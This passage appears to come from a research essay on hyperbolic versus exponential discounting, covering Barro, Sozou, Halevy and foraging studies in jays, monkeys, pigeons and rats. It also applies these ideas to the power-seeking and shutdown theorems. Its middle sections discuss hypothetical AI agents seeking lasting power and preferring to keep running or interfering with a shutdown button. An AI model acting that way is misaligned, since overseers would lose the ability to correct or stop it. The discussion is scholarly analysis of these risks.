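| Exponential, same weight at step 1 | 0.002 | 54.1 |
| Exponential, same total weight over steps 0 to 99 | 0.61 | 59.9 |
| Exponential, same weight at step 25 | 2.22 | 56.8 |
| Exponential, same weight at step 99 | 13.6 | 62.6 |

Whether hyperbolic discounting makes an agent want lasting power more depends on which exponential agent it is compared with. With k = 1, the hyperbolic agent seems to care over a thousand times as much about lasting power as the exponential agent matched at step 1, but about a sixth as much as the one matched at step 99. Matching the total weight is perhaps the fairest method, and by that standard the hyperbolic agent cares nearly four times as much, though this result also depends on where one stops adding up the weights.

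In economics, *Discount functions and self-control problems* (2014) proposes a way to compare hyperbolic and exponential agents that controls for their overall impatience. It concludes that the differences people might attribute to self-control problems result at least partly, and perhaps entirely, from comparing agents that differ in overall impatience.

The column for k = 0.01 supports the view that the level of patience matters more than its shape. Changing k from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the hyperbolic agent's price by almost 27, while replacing its curve with a matched exponential changes the price by at most about 10%. At k = 0.01, the hyperbolic curve and its matched exponential are both nearly straight over a hundred steps, so they differ little.

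This agreement breaks down over much longer periods because the tail of a hyperbola falls so slowly. To the agent with k = 1, steps 10 to 99 are worth 2.26, steps 100 to 999 are worth 2.30, and steps 1,000 to 9,999 are worth another 2.30, although each range is ten times as long as the one before. The exponential agent matched at step 99 would value the first range at 13.6 but the last at less than 10⁻¹⁸. If an agent could secure its position for thousands of steps with one immediate sacrifice, the shape of its discount curve could matter more than any plausible difference in how steeply it discounts the next few steps.

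### A saver that looks exponential

In some settings, an observer couldn't detect the shape of an agent's time preference. Barro (1999), in *Ramsey Meets Laibson in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, studies one such setting, in which a household's discount rate is high for the near future and falls to a constant rate for the distant future. The household can't commit its later selves to any level of spending. Its utility is the logarithm of its spending, so each 1% increase in spending adds the same utility at any level of spending.

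Barro shows that, in equilibrium, this household spends a constant fraction of its wealth, which includes the present value of its future wages. The fraction is 1 divided by the sum of its discount weights. If the household saves enough to have 1% more wealth tomorrow, it will spend 1% more at every later date. With logarithmic utility, the value of this increase depends only on the total weight of those dates, not on how that weight is spread among them. An exponential saver whose weights have the same sum would spend the same way.

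The resulting discount rate lies between the short-run and long-run rates. If the long-run rate is 2% a year and the household is quasi-hyperbolic with a β between 1/2 and 2/3, it acts like an exponential saver with a rate of 3% to 4%. In another of Barro's examples, the household's discount rate starts 50 percentage points above the long-run rate and the excess fades over a few years, yet the household acts as if its rate were 5.2%. Even extreme short-run impatience has a modest effect on saving because it applies to so little of the future.

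If an artificial agent's benefits from more money, computing capacity or influence grew logarithmically, its accumulation might also reveal only its overall patience. This is an inference from Barro's result, which has limits that matter here. The discount weights must have a finite sum, which rules out the plain hyperbola. Barro also sets aside equilibria in which a lapse affects later choices. Personal rules sustained by such effects allowed the saver in Bernheim and colleagues' model to accumulate when rich but not when poor.

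The ability to commit also affects the result. If the household had fixed its spending plans in the distant past, it would now act on the long-run rate of 2%. Barro therefore suggests comparing saving across societies that offer different means of commitment. *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models* likewise shows that a time-consistent model can reproduce the behavior of some short-sighted households, but the two models do not match in all circumstances.

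### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

If these theorems do not apply to real agents, they are poor evidence that patience drives power seeking. Most of the objections concern what agents want and apply equally whatever the agent's discount curve.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that counting rearranged goals reveals little about how an agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Likewise, an agent that has learned its values from reasonably good training may be unlikely to end up with them rearranged.

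Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though they think it may be hard to find ones that avoid harmful power seeking. Krakovna and Kramar go further by rearranging rewards only for states that the agent never met in training. In a second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that they treat all goals that fit the training as equally likely, which would mean that an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes might still steal an albino one. Current AI systems carry lessons over to new cases, so this is a serious objection to using n/(n + 1) as a forecast. The theorem still shows what could happen where training has taught an agent nothing relevant.

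Thorstad also tests the counting argument by imagining that the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the symmetry argument implies that most goals favor going there. Then either designers can remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same, in which case counting states is not a good guide.

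This is a strong objection to results that depend on the number of states. It has less force against Tarsney's simplest definition of power, under which one position is stronger than another only if it offers everything the other does and more. An agent that stays out of Dreamland but can enter later has more power in this sense, however many states Dreamland contains. (Tarsney does not discuss Dreamland, so this reply is an inference.)

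Tarsney points out a different weakness in his own definition. It often can't rank two positions. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome but one will choose the first position because it guarantees a good result, while the second gives only an 11/12 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome instead of 1/9. Without knowing more about the agent's goals, we can't predict which position it will seek.

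Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could avoid this problem. He thinks the results are most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, since being able to bring about nearly any outcome helps with almost any goal. They would be less informative about agents in a world of many competitors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

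The step from seeking power to harming people also needs further argument. Thorstad notes that an agent with high POWER is just in a good position to achieve its goals, which might be to save the whales. Tarsney agrees that his own results don't show whether real agents will have harmful goals. But he says that even a 50% chance of power seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry.

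Thorstad's criticism of Thornley concerns the First Theorem. When Thorstad asks his dog to drop something, the dog does, although it would have preferred to eat the thing if he hadn't asked. An artificial agent might similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The agent might take the request as a warning that continuing would be dangerous, and it might also care about respecting the request for its own sake.

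Thorstad does not discuss the Third Theorem, but the second reason would affect it too. An agent that cares whether it has respected a request will not be indifferent between two histories just because they have the same utilities and time of shutdown. Thornley answers that training might teach an agent to avoid only particular ways of interfering with the button. A patient agent would then have reason to use resources to look for other ways. Who is right depends on how well such training generalizes, and neither the theorems nor Thorstad's examples can settle that.

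Training may also make an agent care less about shutdown without making it impatient. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between histories of different lengths, which violates the completeness condition. Such an agent can be patient within a life of any given length. Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much performance. In his example, an agent lives for two steps unless it presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button to collect an extra coin, while the trained agent is equally likely to choose either length, even if the longer life would bring a thousand coins.

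## Does a hyperbolic curve always lead to changes of plan?

The first three views all begin with an agent whose hyperbolic discounting makes it drop its own plans. Hyperbolic discounting has this effect if it reflects a taste, meaning that the agent cares less about rewards the further off they are. But an agent may also discount a reward because it doubts that the reward will ever arrive, as when an employer may go bankrupt before paying a bonus. An agent with a certain kind of doubt has an exactly hyperbolic curve but keeps to its plans.

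### A hyperbola made of doubts

The evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou showed this in 1998, and *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* (Story, Moutoussis and Dolan, 2016) sets out the mathematics. Suppose an agent may lose a promised reward at any moment, with a constant hazard rate λ. The reward then survives to time t with probability e^(−λt). If the agent has no other reason to discount, this probability is its discount weight, so it discounts exponentially.

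Now suppose the agent doesn't know the hazard rate. Its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so they have the density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). To find the chance that the reward survives to time t, the agent averages over all the possible rates:

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt).

The hyperbola is thus a weighted average of exponential curves, one for each possible hazard rate. A simpler case shows why such an average flattens out. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be risky, with a 50% chance of surviving each day, or safe, with a 90% chance. Its chance of surviving the first day is 70%. A reward that has lasted ten days is almost certainly safe, so its chance of surviving the eleventh day is close to 90%.

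### What the agent learns by waiting

If the reward is still there after a time s, high hazard rates have become less likely. The agent multiplies its original density by e^(−λs), the chance of surviving that long at each rate. The result is another exponential distribution, with a mean of k/(1+ks). The agent's new weight for a reward t periods away is therefore

1/(1 + kt/(1+ks)) = (1+ks) / (1+k(s+t)).

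This is the weight it originally gave that date, multiplied by 1+ks. The multiplier is the same for every date, so the agent meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency.

Suppose an agent is choosing between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, k is 1, and the payer's bankruptcy would cancel both prizes. On Monday the agent values them at 8 and 10, just as before. If the payer is still solvent on Tuesday, the expected hazard rate has fallen from 1 to 1/2, so the 30 is now worth 30/(1 + 1/2), or 20, and the agent waits for it. An agent with a hyperbolic taste values the 30 at only 15 on Tuesday and takes the 16.

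With k = 1, the doubting agent's weights are the same as those of Miller and Yampolskiy's agent after it has frozen its discount function. The doubting agent has no reason to bind itself, because it has no inconsistency to fix. It would also delay the six-step project from the second view by only one step, because it would keep to its plan to start at the next step.

In Sozou's theory, an agent that is unsure of the hazard rate also grows more patient the longer nothing goes wrong. The theory is not about AI, but it suggests that leaving an artificial agent undisturbed could make it more patient as a side effect. If the agent discounts the future because it faces an unknown rate of shutdown, a long run without a shutdown would lengthen its effective horizon.

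Some evidence suggests that people hold such beliefs. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* tested Sozou's theory by asking people how likely they thought they were to receive delayed rewards. According to Story and colleagues, these estimates fell hyperbolically with delay, and people whose estimates fell faster also discounted more steeply. This does not show that people revise their beliefs correctly as time passes, which the agent must do to stay consistent. An agent that still assumed a hazard rate of 1 on Tuesday would take the 16.

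### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Researchers usually infer time inconsistency from choices that people make on a single day. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, shows that this inference needs an extra assumption. He distinguishes time consistency from two other properties:

- Preferences are stationary if, on any one day, adding the same delay to two payments never changes which one the agent prefers.
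- They are time-invariant if the agent ranks payments the same way on every day, counting delays from that day.

Any two of the three properties imply the third. For example, suppose an agent's preferences are stationary and time-invariant, and on Monday it prefers 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday. By time invariance, on Tuesday it prefers 30 on Thursday to 16 on Wednesday. By stationarity, it still prefers the 30 if both prizes come a day earlier, so on Tuesday it prefers 30 on Wednesday to 16 that day, just as it did on Monday.

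An agent with a sliding hyperbolic taste is time-invariant but not stationary, so it can't be consistent. Sozou's agent is not stationary either, but it is consistent because it updates its weights as it learns. An agent can also be inconsistent without a hyperbolic curve. For example, if it discounts exponentially with δ = 0.6 on Monday and δ = 0.5 on Tuesday, it plans on Monday to wait for the 30 but takes the 16 on Tuesday.

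The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that time consistency has some intuitive appeal as a requirement, but stationarity has none. If he is right, a hyperbolic curve is not in itself a sign of irrationality.

### Who actually reverses

Halevy measured all three properties in first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students chose between $100 and a payment a week later that ranged from $99 to $110. In the first session, they made these choices with the $100 due that day and with it due in four weeks. Four weeks later they chose again, when the delayed $100 had become immediate. Halevy then ran a similar experiment with a five-week gap, in which the students did not know beforehand that they would choose again.

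For each set of choices, Halevy recorded the smallest later payment that a student would accept, and compared the three figures.

| Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent | Agent that fits | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Exponential, fixed δ | 41 | 22 |
| No | Yes | No | Sliding hyperbolic | 12 | 6 |
| Yes | No | No | Exponential, changing δ | 25 | 12 |
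| No | No | Yes | Sozou's agent | 15 | 3 |
| No | No | No | None of these | 24 | 16 |

Nearly half of the students were time-consistent, or more than half if we ignore differences of $1. Of the 18 students in the second row, only 8 were more impatient about immediate payments than about later ones. So 8 of the 176 students behaved exactly as a sliding hyperbolic taste predicts, whether or not we ignore differences of $1. Some students in the last row may have had such a taste but answered erratically.

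In the first experiment, 61 students changed their choices, and 25 of them had looked like exponential discounters in the first session. Students whose choices in that session were not stationary were still more likely to change them later: about 71% did, compared with 38% of those whose choices were stationary. Of the 61 students who changed their choices, only 37 became less patient, which is not significantly more than half.

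A shortage of cash may explain many of these changes. In the first experiment, 25 students took the immediate $100 every time in at least one session, and 18 of them were among the 37 who became less patient. A student who runs out of money in week 4 may drop a patient plan whatever the shape of her discount curve. Halevy suggests that some of the consistent students in the fourth row did not trust the experimenter at first but were willing to wait once the payments proved reliable. About half of these consistent students showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because they expected to miss classes late in the term.

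These results are about money and may not carry over to work. Halevy discusses an experiment by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger in which people were inconsistent on average about when to do tedious tasks but consistent about money. He suspects that the design caused the difference, since participants made their first decisions about work in a laboratory and later ones online. If the difference is real, it matters for the argument that inconsistent agents put off gaining power, because the sacrifice needed to gain power is often effort.

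### Reversals that are part of the plan

The economists Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) point out in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that Sozou's theory explains the curve but not the reversals that Strotz described. They argue that it even predicts the opposite, because an agent should become more determined to wait as the rewards keep surviving. Whether the agent does depends on what threatens the rewards. If one event would cancel both, the 30 is worth 1.25 times as much as the 16 on both Monday and Tuesday. If separate accidents could destroy them, seeing both survive is twice as much evidence of safety, and the 30 is worth 22.50 on Tuesday.

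Dasgupta and Maskin consider uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and should ripen on day 5, while the blackberries are worth 14 and should ripen on day 10. Crows may eat the fruit first, at a hazard rate of 0.1 per day. Each bush may also ripen early, and the chance of this is 5 percentage points for each day before its due date, or 25% for the raspberries and 50% for the blackberries.

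Under Dasgupta and Maskin's formula, the raspberries are worth 6.52 at the start and the blackberries 7.00, so the bird watches the blackberries. If nothing has ripened by day 4, the raspberries are worth 9.08 and the blackberries 8.75, so the bird switches. Much of the blackberries' value came from the chance that they would ripen early, and that chance has shrunk. The raspberries' chance of ripening early has shrunk too, but this matters less because they are due the next day.

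This is a real reversal, but it is not inconsistent. A bird that could plan on day 0 would plan to switch if nothing had ripened, and would give up nothing to prevent the switch.

The same tendency can lead to real inconsistency in unusual conditions. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that animals can judge how large a reward is and when it is likely to arrive, but not the exact probabilities. Animals therefore evolve urges that work well on average. In a laboratory where food arrives on fixed dates and there are no crows, a bird with the blackbird's urges would still start by waiting for the 14 and then switch to the 10. It would lose 4 by switching, so it could gain by committing itself to the 14. An artificial agent trained on tasks where rewards often come early might pick up a similar habit, though nobody has shown this.

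### Hyperbolic answers from miscalculation

People may also make hyperbolic choices because they find it hard to work out what a delayed payment is worth. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) tested this with tasks that involved no delay. Participants valued immediate payments such as $50 "shrunk" by 4% 12 times, which comes to about $30.60. They undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times, which is the hyperbolic pattern. As the number of steps rose, their apparent impatience fell 86% as fast as it did when the number of months rose in matching questions about delays.

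People who were unsure of their answers, or who answered the same question differently the second time, were much more hyperbolic. Among the rest, impatience declined only about a tenth as much with longer delays. Enke and colleagues infer that errors cause at least 90% of the decline. The link with uncertainty also appeared when they compared each person's more and less certain answers, so differences between people don't fully explain it. Answers became more hyperbolic when the researchers wrote the amounts or dates as arithmetic problems and set a time limit.

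Such errors need not make anyone change plans. They depend mainly on the length of the interval between two payments, and the interval from Tuesday to Wednesday is one day whether a person considers it on Monday or on Tuesday. Enke and colleagues did find a small extra preference for immediate payments. Moving both payments several months into the future reduced people's implied annual discount rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Errors probably do not explain this effect, because it was no larger among people who were unsure of their answers, and the shrinking tasks produced the opposite effect.

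*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) takes a more moderate position, attributing only part of the hyperbolic pattern to complexity. In its model, the difficulty of comparing options exaggerates real hyperbolic discounting when people state how much money now would be as good as a later payment. When they instead state how long a delay they would accept, the difficulty makes their discounting look less hyperbolic than it is.

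Researchers also disagree about using matching tasks that lack the feature under study. Some criticized Ryan Oprea's use of such tasks to study lotteries, and he replied in 2025 that some of their criticisms refute claims he had not made. That exchange was about risk rather than delay. If Enke and colleagues are right, human discount curves are a poor guide to artificial agents, since a program can easily multiply by 0.96 twelve times.

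### Making the same offer again

On Monday, an agent with a hyperbolic taste and one with Sozou's beliefs make the same choices between any two dated prizes. Both take 16 on Monday over 30 on Tuesday, but prefer 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday. A researcher who offers them such choices can't tell them apart until Tuesday, when their choices differ.

The researcher therefore has to repeat the offer after time has passed, while ruling out other reasons for a change. Fixed and announced delivery dates rule out the blackbird's reason for switching. The agent should not be shorter of resources the second time. It should also not see its earlier answers, in case it repeats them just to seem consistent. Halevy did not show the students their first answers for this reason.

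For Sozou's agent, it also matters who makes the second offer. If a new payer offers 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, the agent has no evidence that this payer is reliable, so it starts again with k = 1 and takes the 16. With an artificial agent, a researcher could save a copy on Monday and run it twice on Tuesday, once with the original offer still open and once with the same offer from a new payer. An agent with a hyperbolic taste would take the 16 both times, while Sozou's agent would take it only from the new payer.

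## Are impatient animals short-sighted or good foragers?

Researchers can't describe an offer to a pigeon, so the bird has to learn by trial and error how much food each choice brings and how long the food takes to arrive. By the time researchers measure its preferences, it has collected the delayed food many times, so unlike Sozou's agent, it has little reason to doubt that the food will come. Yet animals in these experiments will often give up half a meal to avoid waiting a few seconds. Many psychologists attribute this to a hyperbolic preference for immediate rewards, while many biologists suspect that the animals follow a simple rule that brings them plenty of food in the wild but works badly in the laboratory.

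### Finding the point of indifference

In 1987, the psychologist James Mazur introduced a standard way of measuring discounting. A pigeon chooses between two keys. Pecking one brings a small amount of grain after a fixed delay, and the other brings a larger amount after an adjustable delay. The adjustable delay gets longer when the pigeon favors the larger amount and shorter when it favors the smaller one, and eventually settles where the bird chooses both keys equally often. The researcher then changes the fixed delay and starts again.

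The resulting pairs of delays show the shape of the discount curve, as Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) explain in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*. If the larger amount is three times the smaller one, and the smaller one arrives after d seconds, a hyperbolic discounter is indifferent between them when the larger one arrives after 3d + 2/k seconds. An exponential discounter is indifferent when the larger one arrives a fixed number of seconds after the smaller one, whatever d is.

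| Delay to the smaller amount (seconds) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest acceptable delay to the larger, hyperbolic, k = 1 | 5 | 17 | 32 | 62 |
| Longest acceptable delay to the larger, exponential, δ = 0.76 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 24 |

Mazur's pigeons followed the hyperbolic pattern, and researchers have fitted its curve, 1/(1+kt), to animals' choices ever since. But in *Ventral striatum supports Methylphenidate therapeutic effects on impulsive choices*, hyperbolic and exponential curves both fit the choices of three monkeys closely, and the exponential curve fit better in 85% of cases.

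The curves are very steep. According to *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys*, a reward typically loses half its value in one to five seconds, in species ranging from monkeys to guppies, which corresponds to a k between 0.2 and 1 per second. With k = 0.5, food a minute away would be worth 1/31 as much as food now, and food an hour away less than a thousandth as much. But as Pearson, Hayden and Platt (2010) point out in *Explicit information reduces discounting behavior in monkeys*, some animals store food for later, stalk prey and travel long distances to good feeding sites. An animal that always discounted rewards as steeply as it does in the laboratory would do none of this.

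A hyperbolic curve also predicts preference reversals. If the larger amount in the table comes 10 seconds after the smaller one, a bird with k = 1 should take the smaller amount when it is less than 4 seconds away and the larger amount when the smaller one is further away than that. Leonard Green and colleagues reported such a reversal in pigeons in 1981. Other researchers have since found reversals in rats and people, according to *Pigeons’ (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts* (Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie, 2024).

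In Halevy's terms, such results show that the birds' preferences are not stationary, but not that the birds are inconsistent. Experiments in which pigeons can commit themselves in advance come closer to showing inconsistency.

### Food per minute

Biologists who study foraging usually assume that natural selection favors animals that collect the most food per unit of time in the long run. Such an animal does not discount future food, but it may still prefer a small meal now to a large one later, because it could spend the waiting time finding other food.

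Its choices can even look exactly hyperbolic. Suppose each meal costs the animal τ seconds on top of the delay, perhaps for travel, and the animal ranks meals by amount divided by total time. A meal of size A after a delay t then scores

A/(τ + t) = (A/τ) × 1/(1 + t/τ),

which is a hyperbola with k = 1/τ. An animal with two seconds of extra time per meal would look like a discounter with k = 0.5. Mazur's procedure alone cannot tell the two apart.

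In *When is it adaptive to be patient?*, Fawcett, McNamara and Houston (2012) found that exponential discounting is an animal's best policy only in restricted circumstances. They predict preference reversals whenever waiting for one reward means losing opportunities elsewhere. The direction of the reversal depends on whether the animal will face the same choice repeatedly.

In 2001, the biologists Stephens and Anderson proposed a simpler rule. They suggested that an animal considers only the next reward available from each option and divides its size by the time until it arrives. They tested this with blue jays by presenting the same amounts and delays in two ways:

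- In the two-way choice, the jay waited 30, 60 or 90 seconds between trials. It then chose between two food pellets after a short delay (5 or 50 seconds) and four pellets after a long one (60 or 90 seconds).
- In the patch version, every trial began with two pellets after the short delay. The jay could then stay for two more, which arrived when the larger reward would have come, or leave and begin the wait for the next trial.

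A jay that always stays gets as much food per hour as one that always chooses four pellets, and a jay that always leaves gets as much as one that always chooses two. But a jay that considers only the next reward will behave differently in the two versions. Suppose the short delay is 5 seconds and the long one is 60.

| Wait between trials | Pellets per hour from two pellets, or leaving | Pellets per hour from four pellets, or staying | Rule's choice, two-way | Rule's choice, patch |
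|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 206 | 160 | Two | Leave |
| 60 s | 111 | 120 | Two | Stay |
| 90 s | 76 | 96 | Two | Stay |

In the two-way choice, the wait between trials is already over when the jay decides. It compares two pellets in 5 seconds (0.4 per second) with four pellets in 60 seconds (0.07 per second), and takes the two pellets in every row. When the wait between trials is 60 or 90 seconds, this gets it less food than choosing four would.

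In the patch, a jay that leaves must wait before its next meal. With a 90-second wait, the jay compares two pellets in 55 seconds if it stays with two pellets in 95 seconds if it leaves, so it stays. A jay that always leaves gets two pellets per visit. Staying adds two pellets and 55 seconds to each visit, which raises the jay's long-run intake only if the extra pellets arrive faster than its average. The rule compares these same two rates, so it gives the best answer in all three rows.

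Stephens and Anderson's jays chose the larger total more often in the patch version, especially when the short delay was relatively long. They also shifted towards it more readily as the wait between trials increased. *Optimal Short-Sighted Rules* describes the result as evidence that short-sighted choices can pay in the long run.

However, the jays in the experiment may still have preferred immediate rewards. At the decision point in the patch, both options lead to two pellets, so any impatient animal that considers only the next reward will choose the option that delivers them sooner. A steep hyperbolic discounter, a steep exponential discounter and a jay that divides food by time would all stay in the patch when the wait is longer than 50 seconds.

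Stephens and McLinn (2003), in *Choice and context*, ran a better test of whether jays use the same rule in both settings. Each visit now began with the four pellets, and the jay could then stay for two more or leave. If it left, it got its next four pellets 60 seconds later. It therefore chose between two pellets soon and four later, as in the two-way choice, so a jay using the same next-reward rule in both settings should have chosen the same way in each.

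The jays were much more patient in this patch. Stephens and McLinn concluded that if one rule governs both settings, it is probably more complex. A second experiment supported part of the original idea, because the jays' choices did not change when the researchers divided the same total delay differently between travel and search.

Some studies have found a similar difference in other species. Gomes-Ng and colleagues cite experiments in which rats tolerated longer delays in a patch than in a two-way choice. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* (Carter, Pedersen and McCullough, 2015) found that people also made better choices in a patch, but a later study with people found no difference.

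### The wait after the reward

An animal might choose smaller, sooner rewards just to get through more trials, so many psychologists added a wait after each reward. They made this wait longer after the sooner reward, so that both options took the same total time. In that design, the larger reward always brings more food per hour, so an animal that prefers the smaller one must either be impatient or have missed how the waits work.

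Pearson, Hayden and Platt tested the second explanation with two rhesus monkeys, which chose amounts of juice by looking at one of two bars on a screen. Each bar's length showed the delay before the juice and shrank as time passed. In the usual version, the screen went blank after the juice arrived. In two other versions, the bar also showed the wait after the juice and kept shrinking until the trial ended.

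In the usual version, k was 0.48 for one monkey and 0.22 for the other. With the full wait on display, Pearson and colleagues reported values of 0.11 and 0.04, so a reward took roughly 10 to 20 seconds to lose half its value instead of two to five. The monkeys became more patient only after the researchers switched to showing the full wait on every trial, not while the versions alternated within a session. They became impatient again when the researchers stopped showing it. The monkeys may have learned a way of choosing over many trials without working out each choice from the bars.

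In 2013, Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden gave monkeys a constant wait after every reward and varied its length from 0 to 10 seconds. According to *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine*, the monkeys' choices fitted those of an animal that maximizes its long-run intake but treats the wait as shorter than it is.

Whether the monkeys misjudged the time is a separate question. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* points out that animals usually judge intervals from milliseconds to minutes quite accurately. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* suggests that animals pay less attention after a reward because they have less control over what happens then.

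Such a mistake could make a monkey look impatient even if it is trying to get as much juice per minute as possible. Suppose each trial lasts 6 seconds, with 1 second between trials, and the wait after the reward averages 3 seconds. A monkey that has learned the average wait, but not that short delays lead to long waits, will rank rewards by A/(1 + 3 + t). It will look like a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.25. If it counts only 1 second of the average wait, k will be 0.5.

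### Monkeys that leave on time

Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, gave four rhesus monkeys both kinds of task in the same sessions. The two-way choices used the trial times in the calculation above. The monkeys' k values were 0.38, 0.43, 0.50 and 0.77, so a reward lost half its value with a delay of 1.3 to 2.6 seconds.

In the patch task, a monkey that stayed got juice after 0.6 seconds. The first drink was 333 microliters, and each later drink was about 22 microliters smaller than the one before. A monkey that left got nothing for 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds, depending on the session, but its next drink was the full amount again. An impatient monkey should stay too long, because leaving delays the next drink.

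Suppose leaving takes 8 seconds. If we count 1 second between trials and ignore the time the monkey spends choosing, we can compare three ways of deciding when to leave.

| How the monkey decides | Drinks before leaving | Juice per second (microliters) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes long-run intake | 9 | 94 |
| Considers only the next drink, hyperbolic with k = 0.5 | 12 | 90 |
| Considers only the next drink, divides its size by the delay | 15 | 81 |

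Stephens and Anderson's short-sighted next-reward rule worked perfectly in the jays' patch but does worst here. It counts only the first drink in a fresh patch and omits the many that follow, so a monkey using it leaves the old patch too late.

The real monkeys came close to maximizing their intake. After Blanchard and Hayden excluded a few extreme visits, one monkey's behavior was not detectably different from optimal, and the other three stayed slightly too long. All four left much earlier than their two-way choices predicted. Monkeys did not reliably stay longer in patches on days when they were more impatient in the two-way task.

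Blanchard and Hayden conclude that foraging tasks are the better measure of an animal's time preference. Hayden (2016), in *Time discounting and time preference in animals*, goes further and argues that animals may discount only weakly, or may even maximize their long-run intake while not fully accounting for the wait after a reward. *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys* also counts against a single steep discount curve. It found that monkeys preferred sequences in which rewards grew larger. Discounting alone would explain this only if the monkeys valued later rewards more, but they discounted in the ordinary way when choosing between two options.

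This is strong evidence against assuming that a monkey's k in one task applies to another. It is weaker evidence that monkeys have no impatience, since three of the four stayed a little too long. Hayden took part in most of this work, which used only two to four monkeys per study, so studies of other species by other researchers are especially important.

### Pigeons that stay too long

Gomes-Ng and colleagues repeated the jay experiments with six pigeons. The small reward was two servings of wheat after 5, 30 or 55 seconds, and the large one was four servings after 60 seconds. The pigeons pecked colored keys to stay or leave, whereas the jays had moved between perches.

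In the two-way choice, the pigeons preferred the small reward at every delay and almost always took it when it was 5 seconds away. In the patch, they looked patient when staying led to the larger total and impatient when they received the large reward first and could stay for the small one, but they stayed in both cases. They preferred to stay even when the small reward was 60 seconds away and leaving would have brought the large one just as soon.

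Their intake shows that the labels "patient" and "impatient" explain little. The intake figures are based on the delays and exclude the time spent eating. The first patch version starts with the small reward, and the second starts with the large one.

| Delay to the small reward | Servings per minute: small, or leaving the first patch | Large, or staying in the first patch | Leaving the second patch | Staying in the second patch |
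|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 2.7 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 30 s | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 55 s | 1.3 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

With a delay of 5 seconds, the "impatient" two-way choice brought the most food, and the "patient" decision to stay in the first patch brought less. At 55 seconds, the pigeons' two-way choices lost them almost half the food they could have had. Neither a constant degree of patience nor a constant effort to maximize food intake fits all these choices.

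Gomes-Ng and colleagues offer two explanations for the bias towards staying. The first is that pigeons often find more grain near the first grain, so they may have evolved to stay where they have just eaten, whereas blue jays hide food in many places and may be more willing to move on. The second is that the lights on the keys may also have influenced the pigeons' choices. Staying kept on a light that the pigeons associated with food, while leaving switched on a light that meant 40 seconds without food. The jays could turn away from their equivalent signal more easily.

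They also reject the assumption that the procedures are economically equivalent. In the second patch, a bird can collect both rewards in one visit, which it can never do in a two-way choice. The first patch matches the two-way choice in food per minute, but the bird there chooses between two equal rewards at different delays. Patience in such a patch is therefore poor evidence of self-control, and this criticism also applies to Stephens and Anderson's original comparison.

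### Rats with one curve for both tasks

The best evidence for a stable time preference comes from rats. In *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, 2019), rats could keep pressing a lever for sugar water, getting less with each press, or leave for a full patch. They stayed longer when travel took longer, as foraging theory predicts, but consistently stayed too long. In the first experiment, they took about 3.4 more rewards per patch than the best policy would.

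One of the experiments kept each trial at 15 seconds but moved 3 seconds of waiting from after the reward to before it. This didn't change the rats' intake per minute, so an animal that cares only about intake should have ignored it. But the rats left 2.3 rewards earlier. In another experiment, Kane and colleagues lengthened the wait after the reward from 3 to 12 seconds. A second group of rats left earlier, as they should have, and overstayed by about the same amount as before, so simply overlooking that wait doesn't explain the first result.

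Kane and colleagues then compared ten models of the rats' foraging. The best-fitting one discounted rewards by a weighted average of two exponential curves, one steep and one shallow. They call this quasi-hyperbolic, though it differs from Laibson's version. The same type of curve also best fit choices between two options.

The rats seem to have had a real preference for early rewards that affected both tasks, but its exact strength in one task did not reliably match its strength in the other. For three of the eight rats, a curve fitted to foraging predicted two-way choices better than a curve fitted to those choices did. But for all eight, the curve fitted to two-way choices predicted foraging worse than the one fitted to foraging.

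### Neurons with different time scales

A mixture of exponential curves may have a basis in the brain. Dopamine neurons signal whether an outcome is better or worse than an animal expected. Two papers published together in *Nature* in 2025 found that these neurons have different discount rates in mice, although most models of learning use the same rate for all of them.

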